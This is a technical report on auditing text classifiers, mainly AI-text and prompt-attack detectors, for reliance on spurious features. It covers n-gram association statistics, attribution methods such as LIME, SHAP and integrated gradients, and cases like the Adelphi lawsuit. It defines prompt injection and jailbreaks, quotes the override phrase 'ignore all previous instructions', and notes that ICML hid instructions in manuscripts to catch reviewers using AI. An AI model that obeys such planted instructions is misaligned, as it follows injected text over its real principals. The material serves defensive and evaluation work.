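# Detecting reliance on spurious features in text classifiers

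## What a spurious feature is and how a classifier comes to use one

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". It chooses the label using features of the text, such as a word, a sequence of words, a formatting mark or the length. A spurious feature, also called a shortcut or an artefact, is correlated with the label in one dataset but is not part of what the label means, so the correlation can break in other data. A classifier that relies on such a feature may score almost perfectly in testing and then fail in use. Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because researchers usually split one dataset into training and test sets, and the same accidental correlation is present in both.

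### Two classifiers and what their mistakes cost

An AI-text detector labels a text as written by a human or by a language model. Supervised detectors are neural networks trained on texts of both kinds, each labelled with its source. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors of this type. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that both were trained on very large sets of human writing and AI-generated "mirrors" of it. Zero-shot detectors are not trained on labelled examples. They use an existing language model to compute a statistic, typically how predictable the text is to that model, and flag the text as AI-generated if the statistic falls on one side of a threshold.

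A prompt-attack detector screens the inputs to a language model and labels each one as benign or as an attack. An attack can be a prompt injection or a jailbreak. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, to get the model to follow it instead of its real instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers train these detectors on known attacks and ordinary requests, which often come from quite different sources.

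The false positive rate is the share of human-written or benign texts that a classifier wrongly flags. Turnitin, a detection service that many universities use, reports a rate below 1% for whole documents. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, point out that even this rate produces many wrongful flags over millions of student submissions.

A New York case shows how a student can be punished after an AI detector flags an essay. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, received a zero for an essay in a world civilisation course. His professor's misconduct report cited a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby said two other detection programs had given the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university kept the violation on file and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop; a second offence could have meant expulsion,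 according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding. She held that a later email from the professor undermined the accusation, and that the university had denied Newby an adviser, ignored his evidence and let the same official issue the finding and hear the appeal. She did not rule on who wrote the essay or on the detector's accuracy, so the case doesn't establish whether the flag was wrong.

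Peer reviewers also risk being wrongly accused of using AI. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and Saha and colleagues calculate that a false positive rate of 0.1% at that scale would mean 75 wrongful accusations. In their tests on reviews written before language models could have helped, the AI detector Pangram flagged none as AI and another detector, GPTZero, flagged 1%. Pangram flagged 3.1% and GPTZero 3.4% of human reviews that a model had polished only for grammar and flow, which several conferences allow.

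Under the NeurIPS (2026) rules for position papers, a reviewer who uses AI to write reviews may lose any paper they submitted to the same track. The track's chairs also rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for AI writing, with Pangram scores as the main evidence. ICML has already rejected the papers of reviewers who broke its ban, about 2% of authors according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. Its organisers caught them without a classifier, by hiding instructions in the manuscripts.

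When a prompt-attack detector wrongly flags a request, the user loses less, usually just the answer to a question. But the detector can systematically flag certain kinds of honest requests. For example, someone who teaches office staff about security may well paste in the sentence "ignore all previous instructions" and ask what it does. Over-defense means flagging benign inputs like this one because they superficially resemble attacks.

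### Why training rewards any predictive feature

Before a classifier can process a text, a component known as a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "in conclusion" is a 2-gram if each word is one token. The training set consists of N texts x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N. The classifier f has a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and outputs a probability for each label. A loss function ℓ turns each output into a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Training then looks for the θ with the lowest average penalty, which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write as

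θ* = arg min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Only the texts and their labels enter this expression. The reason why a feature goes with a label appears nowhere in it.

Logistic regression, about the simplest trainable classifier, makes the consequence easy to follow. It adds up one weight for each feature present in the text and converts the sum into a probability p that the text is AI-written. Let y be 1 for AI texts and 0 for human ones, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if text i contains feature j and 0 if it does not. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weight of feature j is

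(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ

Suppose training starts with all weights at zero, so that every p is one half. The slope is then (n_human − n_AI) / 2N, where n_human and n_AI are the numbers of human and AI texts that contain the feature. Training moves each weight against its slope, so at the first step a feature that occurs in more AI texts than human texts gets a positive weight, and one that occurs in more human texts gets a negative weight. A turn of phrase typical of language models and a line break left behind by a file converter get the same weight at this step if their counts are the same.

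In later steps, pᵢ − yᵢ is the error that remains on text i. A weight keeps growing only while its feature reduces errors that the other features have not yet removed, so a feature can be strongly associated with the label and still get little weight if other features have already removed those errors. Neural networks learn their own features from the tokens and are much harder to analyse, but they minimise the same kind of average.

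### Negation in natural language inference

The best-known textual example comes from a different task, natural language inference. A classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). To build the two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, the compilers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate something. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of them. Over many thousands of examples, "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction.

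In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well a classifier could predict labels from habits like this. They trained a simple model on the words and word pairs of the hypothesis alone. Although the task requires comparing the hypothesis with the premise, the model chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives roughly 35%. Besides negation, the clues included length and word choice. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer and often stated a purpose, while entailed ones tended to use generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors".

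They then tested three full models, which were given the premise as well as the hypothesis. The best of them on SNLI correctly classified 93.4% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got right and 72.7% of the rest. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. The gap suggests this, though some of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong may be harder inferences.

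The problem is how the words are distributed across the labels, which are themselves correct. Deleting examples does not easily fix it. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

The average loss does little to discourage the shortcut. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that one MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples has only 1,521 entailments with a negation word in the hypothesis. A classifier that got all of them wrong would lose about 0.7 percentage points of training accuracy.

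### Association, and where it comes from

Write A for a feature and Y for the label. The value a of the feature is associated with the label y if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

that is, if knowing the feature changes the probability of the label. Take the double space in M4, a benchmark of human and machine text that includes abstracts from arXiv, the repository of scientific papers. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found a double space in every human abstract there and in 2.2% of the machine ones. In a sample with equal numbers of both, a random abstract is human with probability 0.5, and an abstract with a double space is human with probability 1 / (1 + 0.022), or about 0.98.

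Ravuru and Srivastava call any association of this sort a spurious correlation. That definition is too broad for an audit because it would also make the word "dreadful" spurious in a classifier of hostile film reviews. This report uses a narrower definition, in which an association is spurious if it comes from how someone collected the data. Researchers disagree about borderline cases, but the double space is a clear case.

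A detector of machine-generated text is meant to pick up the author's influence, which is the choice of words and sentence structure made by a person or a language model. The prompt or assignment, the topic, the source website, and the software that extracted and cleaned the text also shape it. Most of these have no fixed relationship to authorship in general, but they often have one within a given corpus, because the compilers collect the human texts in one way and generate the machine texts in another. Each such difference can leave features in the text that are associated with the label even though the author had no part in them.

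For the arXiv abstracts, the second path is the formatting pipeline. The dataset's compilers kept the source's line wrapping in the human abstracts, where the median line is 76 characters long, just under the old 80-column limit. The machine abstracts came from an API without line breaks.

The pattern also changes with the data pipeline. In a later benchmark from the same family (2025), the gap in double spaces has nearly disappeared (4.3% of human abstracts and 6.8% of machine ones contain them), but line breaks still separate the classes, appearing in 90.6% of human abstracts and 26.3% of machine ones. In IDMGSP, a corpus of full scientific papers assembled by other researchers, the line-break pattern reverses, with line breaks in 24% of the machine-written introductions and none of the human ones. Differences in how people and models write would hardly explain that reversal.

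Source and genre work the same way, though less visibly. Pudasaini and colleagues compare two benchmarks for AI-text detection. The human texts in PAN CLEF consist largely of fiction, much of it from Project Gutenberg, and of texts whose writers were disguising their style. The human texts in COLING come from Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and WikiHow. A feature that distinguishes human writing in PAN CLEF may therefore distinguish only novels. Generating a machine-written counterpart to each human text, as the commercial developers do, can narrow such differences by keeping the topic roughly constant across the two labels.

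The same applies to prompt attacks, with the writer's intent in place of authorship. If the attacks in a training set come from a few public lists and the benign inputs come from everyday chat, the length, stock phrases and role-play framing of the listed attacks are associated with the label, whether or not an attack needs them to work.

### Three questions to keep apart

We can ask whether a feature is associated with the label in the data, whether the trained model relies on it, and whether it should. A model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the text stays as fixed as possible. Much confusion in this field comes from answering one of these questions with evidence for another.

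Measuring the association between a feature and a label takes only counting over the texts and their labels, without a model. Ravuru and Srivastava report that in MultiNLI the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for examples with "never" as for examples without it. They add that one cannot tell from this figure alone whether a particular model trained on MultiNLI relies on the word.

Detecting reliance on a feature requires running the model on changed inputs. Two detectors trained on the same data can differ completely in whether they rely on a feature, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy show with two standard language models trained on the M4 arXiv abstracts. DeBERTa's tokenizer collapses runs of spaces and discards line breaks, so wrapped and unwrapped copies of an abstract become the same tokens, and the model cannot rely on the difference. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves both the spaces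 and the line breaks. On test abstracts from the same source, RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.996 and DeBERTa 0.687. (Macro-F1 averages, over the two labels, a score that combines how many texts of that label the detector finds with how often it is right when it assigns the label; 1 is perfect.) RoBERTa's near-perfect score makes reliance on whitespace likely, but proving it would require rewrapping the abstracts and checking whether the predictions change.

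Counts and edits cannot establish whether a model should rely on a feature. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes a logistic regression on simple countable marks, including em dashes, bold type, "Moreover" and leftover chat prefixes. It reached an AUROC of 76 to 82 on one benchmark and 88 to 91 on another. (AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one; 50 is guessing.) The chat prefixes are left over from how someone generated the data, but frequent em dashes may be a real feature of how language models write. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a detector can reasonably use a formatting quirk that AI text shows consistently across contexts. To judge whether a feature belongs in a detector, an auditor has to know how the compilers produced each half of the corpus and whose writing the detector will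 run on.

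## Ranking n-grams by their association with the label

Counting takes the least work of any method for finding features associated with a label. An auditor lists the n-grams in the training data, counts how many texts of each class contain each one, turns the counts into a score, sorts by the score and reads the top of the list. The method comes from feature selection, the older practice of choosing which words a classifier may use. According to the textbook chapter *Text classification and Naive Bayes* (2009), a few badly chosen words rarely matter in feature selection as long as the ranking is roughly right. They matter more in an audit because its conclusions are about particular features.

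### From texts to a table of counts

The auditor first decides what counts as a token. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) stripped punctuation from their texts and split them at whitespace. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), which covers clinical text, describes lower-casing the text and joining multi-word medical terms such as "brain injury" into one token. Such cleaning makes the list shorter and easier to read, but it can delete the feature the auditor is looking for. For example, it would remove the line breaks and double spaces that distinguish human from machine abstracts in the M4 benchmark. For AI-text detectors, at least one pass should keep punctuation, capitals, formatting marks and whitespace.

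The counts for each n-gram then form a two-by-two table. In an invented corpus of 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written peer reviews, for example, the word "thorough" appears in 300 of the AI reviews and 100 of the human ones.

| | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "thorough" | a = 300 | b = 100 |
| Do not contain it | c = 700 | d = 900 |

A review that uses a word five times still counts once, so one repetitive review can't raise the word's rank. A double colon after a bold header appears in 30 of the AI reviews and in none of the human ones. Perhaps it came from a template in the prompt used to generate the AI reviews.

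### Scoring the table

Chi-square compares the observed counts O with the counts E that one would expect if the feature and the label were independent. "Thorough" appears in 400 of the 2,000 reviews and half of all reviews are AI-written, so independence would put it in 200 AI reviews and 200 human ones. With N for the total number of texts,

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

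The four cells contribute 50, 50, 12.5 and 12.5, for a chi-square of 125. If the feature and the label were independent, about 5% of samples would give a value above 3.84 and about 0.1% a value above 10.83. The p-value is the probability, under independence, of a value at least as large as the observed one. Chi-square doesn't show the direction of an association. A word associated just as strongly with human reviews also gets 125, so the auditor has to look at the table to find the direction.

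The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in an AI review by the odds of finding it in a human review:

OR = (a/c) / (b/d) = ad / bc

For "thorough" it is 3.86, where 1 would mean no association. For the double colon b is zero, so the odds ratio is infinite.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how far the feature raises the probability of the label. For an n-gram w,

PMI(w, AI) = log₂ [P(AI | w) / P(AI)]

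Three quarters of the reviews containing "thorough" are AI-written, compared with half of all reviews, so the word's PMI with the AI-written label is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Every review containing the double colon is AI-written, so its PMI is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, which is the maximum when the classes are the same size.

Chi-square therefore ranks "thorough" far above the double colon, 125 to 30.5, and PMI ranks them the other way round. PMI depends only on how exclusively a feature occurs with the label. As Gardner and colleagues note, P(AI) is the same for every n-gram, so sorting by PMI is equivalent to sorting by P(AI | w). A misspelling that occurs in a single AI review therefore also scores 1 bit. Chi-square also grows with the number of texts that show the association. An auditor wants to see both kinds of feature, because a common word can slightly change the scores of hundreds of reviews,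 while a rare formatting mark may determine the predictions for the few that contain it.

Researchers who rank by PMI usually keep rare words from ranking high with a minimum count or with smoothing, which means adding a constant to every count. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 when they looked for words that give away the label in SNLI and MultiNLI. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* reports adding 50 and dropping tokens that occur fewer than five times. The size of the constant can change the ranking. If the auditor adds 10 to both counts for each feature in the invented corpus, the double colon still ranks above "thorough", with an estimated P(AI | w) of 0.80 against 0.74. If the auditor adds 100, "thorough" ranks first, with 0.67 against 0.57.

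Local mutual information (LMI) weights PMI by how often the feature and the label occur together:

LMI(w, AI) = P(w, AI) × log₂ [P(AI | w) / P(AI)]

"Thorough" then scores 0.15 × 0.58, about 0.088 bits, and the double colon 0.015. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues used LMI on FEVER, a dataset of claims that a classifier must check against evidence. The 2-gram "did not" ranked first for refuted claims, which accounted for 83% of its occurrences in the training data. Most of the top ten were negations because of how annotators had altered true claims to make false ones. A weak feature can also rank high because it is frequent. "To be" ranked eighth with 50% of its occurrences in refuted claims, ahead of "unable to" with 88%. LMI still needs a frequency cutoff, at least in practice. *AmbiFC* (2021), on another fact-checking dataset, applies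 it only to 2-grams that occur more than 50 times.

Log-odds with a prior deals with rare words more systematically. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, compared how Democrats and Republicans spoke about abortion in the US Senate. By raw odds ratio, variants of "baby" were Republican words (5.4), but "April" was more so (7.4). A minimum count only moves the problem, because the top of the list fills with words that barely clear it. They instead added imaginary prior observations to both groups and divided the resulting log-odds ratio by its standard error. Applied to document counts, with α imaginary reviews per class that contain the n-gram and β that don't, the calculation is

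δ = ln [(a + α) / (c + β)] − ln [(b + α) / (d + β)]

σ² ≈ 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α) + 1/(c + β) + 1/(d + β)

ζ = δ / σ

With α and β both at 0.5, the double colon's odds ratio becomes a finite 63, but its standard error is so large that ζ is only 2.9, compared with 10.7 for "thorough". The prior can also reflect how common each word is overall. If the auditor adds 100 imaginary reviews to each class, split between reviews with and without the word in the same proportion as in the whole corpus, the double colon's odds ratio drops from 63 to 22, while that of "thorough" drops only from 3.84 to 3.35. In the Senate speeches, this kind of prior replaced "the", "of" and "be" among the top Republican words with stems such as "infant" and "brutal".

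The z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues asks whether the share of AI texts among those with the feature differs from the share p₀ that one would expect without any association:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ = a/(a + b), n = a + b and p₀ = 0.5. For "thorough", the difference is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.025, so z = 10. For the double colon, z = 5.5. When the classes are of equal size, chi-square equals z² multiplied by N/(c + d). This factor is close to 1 for rare features, so the two tests are nearly the same for them.

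| Score | "Thorough" | Double colon | With ten times the data, same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 125 | 30.5 | ten times as large |
| Odds ratio | 3.86 | infinite | the same |
| PMI | 0.58 bits | 1 bit | the same |
| LMI | 0.088 bits | 0.015 bits | the same |
| ζ (α = β = 0.5) | 10.7 | 2.9 | larger |
| z | 10 | 5.5 | about 3.2 times as large |

### The argument that every such association is an artefact

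An n-gram can score highly whether or not its association with the label is spurious. Gardner and colleagues take the radical position that, in tasks that require understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every association between one word and a label is an artefact. For example, "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it is also used sarcastically and under negation, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because the meaning depends on how the words combine. They call a task a competency problem if P(y | xᵢ) is uniform over the labels for every single feature xᵢ, which with two labels means a probability of 0.5 for each.

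They then model how a biased collection process breaks this condition. Someone draws examples from an unbiased source and, whenever feature i appears with the label y = 0, throws the example away with probability rᵢ. Among the examples with the feature that remain, the share with the label y = 1 is

P(y = 1 | xᵢ) = 1 / (2 − rᵢ)

which rises from 0.5 to 1 as rᵢ goes from 0 to 1. On this model, the 0.75 for "thorough" corresponds to an r of two thirds, as if the compilers had started with 300 human reviews containing the word and discarded 200. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the 0.75 in place and shrinks the sampling error around it, so larger datasets have more detectable artefacts. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found far more deviations than a PMI ranking would suggest, and far fewer in a random 24% of the data. Because the z-statistic takes frequency into account, it picked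 up very ordinary words. "For" and "to" had the highest values for neutral hypotheses and "there" the highest for entailment.

The assumption that P(AI | w) is uniform for every word suits AI-text detection poorly. Word frequencies are a large part of what distinguishes one author from another, so the assumption would rule out much of the legitimate evidence. Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that "amazing" is useful to a system meant only to classify real film reviews accurately, and Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disputes the assumption even for language understanding. An auditor can still use the z-statistic to find associations without making this assumption, but then has to judge where those associations come from.

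### Large corpora, rare n-grams and thousands of tests

A significant association can be too weak to matter. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 reviews of each class, and a word appears in 20% of the AI reviews and 19% of the human ones. Its chi-square is 31.9, slightly more than that of the double colon in the small corpus, but its odds ratio is only 1.07. When the label is rare, even a strongly associated word may be a poor guide to the label of a single text. In the newswire collection that *Text classification and Naive Bayes* uses as an example, the word "export" and the topic "poultry" have a chi-square of 284, but only 49 of the 27,701 articles containing "export" are about poultry. Checking an effect size, such as the odds ratio, and the raw percentages alongside the test result helps reveal both problems. Ravuru and Srivastava require a feature to pass a significance test, reach a minimum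 odds ratio and occur in a minimum number of texts.

With few occurrences, the chi-square calculation itself becomes unreliable, because it approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve. A common rule asks for an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. Take an n-gram that appears in four AI reviews and no human ones, so that the expected counts are 2 and 2. Chi-square is 4.01, just past the 5% threshold of 3.84. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by holding the row and column totals fixed and calculating the probability of each possible table directly:

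P(a) = C(a + c, a) × C(b + d, b) / C(N, a + b)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The probability that all four reviews would be AI-written by chance is 0.062. The opposite outcome, four human reviews, is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.125 and the apparent finding disappears.

Testing many n-grams also produces false positives. A corpus of this size easily yields 50,000 distinct n-grams. If none of them were related to the label, testing each at the 5% level would still flag up to about 2,500. The Bonferroni correction reduces this number by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues applied it to the 28,000 words of SNLI at an overall level of 1%, so each word needed a p-value below 0.00000036. With two classes of equal size, that corresponds to a z of about 5. A feature would have to appear in at least 25 texts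 to reach that z, even if all of them were AI-written.

Benjamini-Hochberg control is less strict, because it limits the share of false findings among the n-grams that the auditor keeps. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and keeps the first k n-grams. If the tests are independent, the share of false findings among those kept is on average at most q. With 50,000 n-grams and q at 5%, the auditor keeps at least 1,000 n-grams if the 1,000th p-value is 0.001 or less.

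Associations can also be retested on held-out data. Ravuru and Srivastava split the training data into two parts with the same mix of labels, search one part and retest the findings on the other, where a feature must again be significant and reach the minimum odds ratio. In FEVER, the top ten 2-grams for refuted claims in the training data were also associated with that label in the development data. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) reports no overlap between the top 2-grams of the training and development data in a fact-checking dataset built through a game, as would be expected if the top of each list were mostly chance. Retesting on a held-out part of the same corpus can't expose a fault common to both parts, such as a difference in topic between the two classes.

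### Duplicates, overlapping n-grams, length and topic

All these tests assume that the texts are independent. Generated corpora often violate this assumption because compilers run the same prompt many times or ask several models to rewrite the same source. If the 30 reviews with a double colon were ten near-identical versions of each of three reviews, they would count as only three pieces of evidence, and chi-square would fall from 30.5 to about 3. The auditor should keep only one text from each group of near-duplicates before counting. When splitting the data for replication, the auditor should put all texts that share a source or a prompt in the same part. Otherwise, an association can replicate simply because both parts contain versions of the same text. If every AI review is paired with a human review of the same paper, McNemar's test is more suitable than chi-square. It uses only the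 pairs in which exactly one review contains the feature.

Overlapping n-grams also clutter the list. If models often write "a thorough evaluation", then "thorough", "a thorough", "thorough evaluation" and the full phrase may all rank highly, though they reflect a single habit. *Text classification and Naive Bayes* lists "hong" and "kong" next to each other among the top words for China, and *IndoNLI* (2021), on an Indonesian inference dataset, reports that some of the words with the highest PMI belong to longer expressions. Ravuru and Srivastava group features that tend to occur in the same texts and keep the highest-scoring one from each group. This shortens the list but doesn't identify which part of the phrase a classifier relies on. An auditor can at least find the phrase an n-gram comes from by reading a sample of the texts that contain it.

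When one class has longer documents, almost any common word can appear to be associated with that class. Suppose a word occurs at the same rate in AI and human reviews, once per 1,000 words, but the AI reviews are 600 words long and the human ones 300. The word would then appear in about 451 of the 1,000 AI reviews and 259 of the 1,000 human ones, giving a chi-square of about 80. The auditor can compare reviews of similar length or cut all of them to the same number of words before counting. The auditor can also count occurrences and divide by the total number of words, as Monroe and colleagues do, but then a single review that repeats a word can again have too much influence.

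Topic is harder to deal with because it changes the rate itself. Suppose 800 of the AI reviews and 200 of the human ones are of computer vision papers, and the rest are of learning theory papers. The word "image" appears in half of the vision reviews and 5% of the theory reviews, whether an AI or a human wrote them. It then appears in 410 AI reviews and 140 human ones, which gives it a chi-square of 183 and an odds ratio of 4.3. It outranks "thorough" on both measures, even though AI and human reviewers within each field use it equally often.

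The remedy is to stratify, which means filling a separate table for each topic or source and combining the results. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio does this with

OR = Σₖ (aₖdₖ / Nₖ) / Σₖ (bₖcₖ / Nₖ)

where k runs over the strata. For "image" it comes out at exactly 1. Monroe and colleagues sorted the Senate speeches by topic before comparing the parties, and they compared women with men among Democrats only, because the Democrats had more women senators and a difference between the parties could otherwise pass for one between the sexes. Stratifying works only for differences that someone has recorded. If the compilers didn't note which prompt or website each text came from, the auditor has to guess the strata from the texts.

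### Features that no n-gram count can express

Many plausible shortcuts, such as a text being longer than 400 words, do not correspond to any particular n-gram. Counting n-grams can show that AI reviews contain more bullet points, but not that they tend to have exactly three under each heading. It also cannot capture relations between parts of a text. For example, a well-known shortcut in natural language inference is that the hypothesis is made up entirely of words from its premise, but the shared words are different in every pair.

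The two-by-two table can handle any of these features if someone writes a rule that returns true or false for each text. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose such rules as short pieces of code. They give it training texts without labels, so it can't choose patterns for their association with a label. They then run the code on every text and apply the tests described above to the results. For length, comparing the two distributions may be enough. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes checking length separately from the PMI of words and finding little or no correlation with the label.

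Scoring features one at a time can also hide associations that cancel out. Bold headers might be more common in AI reviews at one conference but more common in human reviews at another, where the review form supplies them. If the two conferences are pooled, headers may be equally common in AI and human reviews, which would make chi-square zero. A neural network that can tell the conferences apart could still use the headers.

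No score in this section depends on the detector under audit. This is the most important limit, and it would remain even if the counts had none of these faults. For example, the line breaks in the M4 abstracts have the same chi-square whether the detector is RoBERTa or DeBERTa, even though DeBERTa's tokenizer discards them.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether words associated with a label influence a model's predictions. They gave each model a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then the reverse, and averaged the two predicted probabilities of the label. Among the words they had assigned to each label, they compared the 50 with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. For the language model ALBERT, trained on SNLI, the average probability was higher for the high-scoring words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.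 For RoBERTa, trained on an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points.

They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence. An average over 50 words also can't show which of them matter, so if "thorough" ranks first, the auditor still has to test the detector on that word.

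## Attribution: which words a prediction is credited to

An attribution method scores how much each part of a text contributed to a single prediction. Unlike association scores, these scores depend on the trained detector, so an auditor can use them to check whether a word such as "thorough" contributed to its predictions on actual reviews.

The methods disagree most when features overlap, as a toy detector shows. It responds to only two features of a peer review, the word "thorough" and the double colon after a bold header. A higher score means the review looks more AI-written.

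| The review contains | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 |
| "Thorough" alone | 1 |
| The double colon alone | 2 |
| Both | 2 |

The problem is how to divide the score of 2 that a review with both features gets.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out deletes one feature, runs the detector again and records how far the score falls. With f(x) for the detector's score on text x, feature j gets

φⱼ = f(x) − f(x without j)

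Deleting "thorough" leaves the score at 2, so the word gets a credit of 0, while the double colon gets a credit of 1 because deleting it lowers the score to 1. A 300-word review needs 301 runs of the classifier, one for the original and one for each deletion.

Deleting "thorough" from this review doesn't change its score, so leave-one-out gives the word 0. That is misleading about the detector, because the word adds a full point in any review without a double colon. The two features are partly redundant, and leave-one-out tests a word only while everything that could replace it is still present. If either feature alone were enough for a score of 2, both would get 0, leaving the score unexplained. The same could happen with a machine-written review that has a dozen overlapping signs, making every word appear irrelevant.

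Probabilities can hide effects too. If a deletion lowers the log-odds of "AI-written" from 9 to 7, the probability only falls from 0.9999 to 0.9991. Log-odds are therefore the better measure, if the detector provides them.

### LIME

LIME removes many words at once. It makes copies of the text, masks or deletes a random subset of the tokens in each copy, and runs the detector on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts a copy's score from the tokens the copy kept. The weights w minimise

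Σₖ π(zₖ) [f(zₖ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzₖⱼ]²

where zₖⱼ is 1 if copy k kept token j and 0 if not, and π(zₖ) gives more influence to copies that are closer to the original. The weight wⱼ is the attribution score of token j.

Only four copies are possible for the toy detector. If all four have equal weight, the best fit gives "thorough" a score of 0.5 and the double colon 1.5. If the intact review instead has a weight of 1, the copies missing one feature 0.5 each, and the copy missing both 0.2, the scores are 0.3 and 1.3. As the weight of the copy missing both shrinks to zero, the scores approach the 0 and 1 of leave-one-out. LIME's scores therefore depend on how the copies are weighted, a setting for which the auditor rarely has a principled value.

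LIME can't try every possible altered copy of a real text, so it tries a random sample, and two runs can give different scores. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) used 1,000 copies per text for two neural detectors, which took about 30 seconds per explanation. DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, by default has a language model rewrite the text 100 times for each verdict, so a single explanation would have required about 100,000 rewrites.

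### SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a text, imagine starting with every token masked and restoring the tokens one at a time. Each token gets the change in score at the moment of its return, averaged over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of tokens, S runs over all sets of tokens that don't include j, and v(S) is the score when only the tokens in S are visible. The fraction is the share of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before j.

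The toy detector's two features can be added in two orders. "Thorough" adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after the double colon, for an average of 0.5. The double colon adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.5. These credits add up to 2, the full difference between the review's score and the score with neither feature, a property called completeness. Shapley values therefore can't give every redundant feature zero, but the 0.5 credited to "thorough" doesn't match its effect in either order.

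In a 300-token text, each token's Shapley value is a sum of about 2²⁹⁹ terms, so practical methods approximate it or exploit the model's structure. These methods are usually called SHAP. Schoenegger and colleagues used a variant that arranges the tokens in a tree and divides the credit among groups of tokens before dividing it within them. Another variant, TreeSHAP, works on classifiers made of decision trees.

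*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector of this kind, which applies TreeSHAP to 22 features such as average word length and comma count. Users can subtract the contributions of chosen features from the log-odds and see an adjusted probability. The interface displays a warning that the result is not a prediction of what the detector would output without those features. In the toy example, subtracting the double colon's 1.5 from the score of 2 leaves 0.5, but the detector gives a review containing only "thorough" a score of 1. One of the 22 features is the score from a separate neural detector, and crediting a verdict to that feature does not show which words produced that score.

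### Integrated gradients

Leave-one-out, LIME and the general forms of SHAP need only the detector's outputs, so an auditor can apply them to a commercial service. Integrated gradients requires access to the model itself. A neural network represents each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the score changes as those numbers change. For a confident prediction the gradient can be close to zero even for important words. The method therefore adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline b, such as all zeros or a row of mask tokens, to the actual text x:

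φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

where k runs from 1 to the number of steps, m, and the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results.

We can apply this to the toy detector by treating the features as numbers t and c with any value between 0 and 1. The formula t + 2c − tc reproduces all four scores in the table. At the full review, where both features are 1, its gradients are 0 and 1, the same as the leave-one-out values. Their averages along the path from zero are 0.5 and 1.5, the same as the Shapley values.

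That agreement is partly luck, because another formula, the smaller of t + 2c and 2, also reproduces the table but gives credits of 0.67 and 1.33. The two formulas give the same score to every possible review and differ only at points in between, which don't correspond to any text.

### From single texts to a list of suspects

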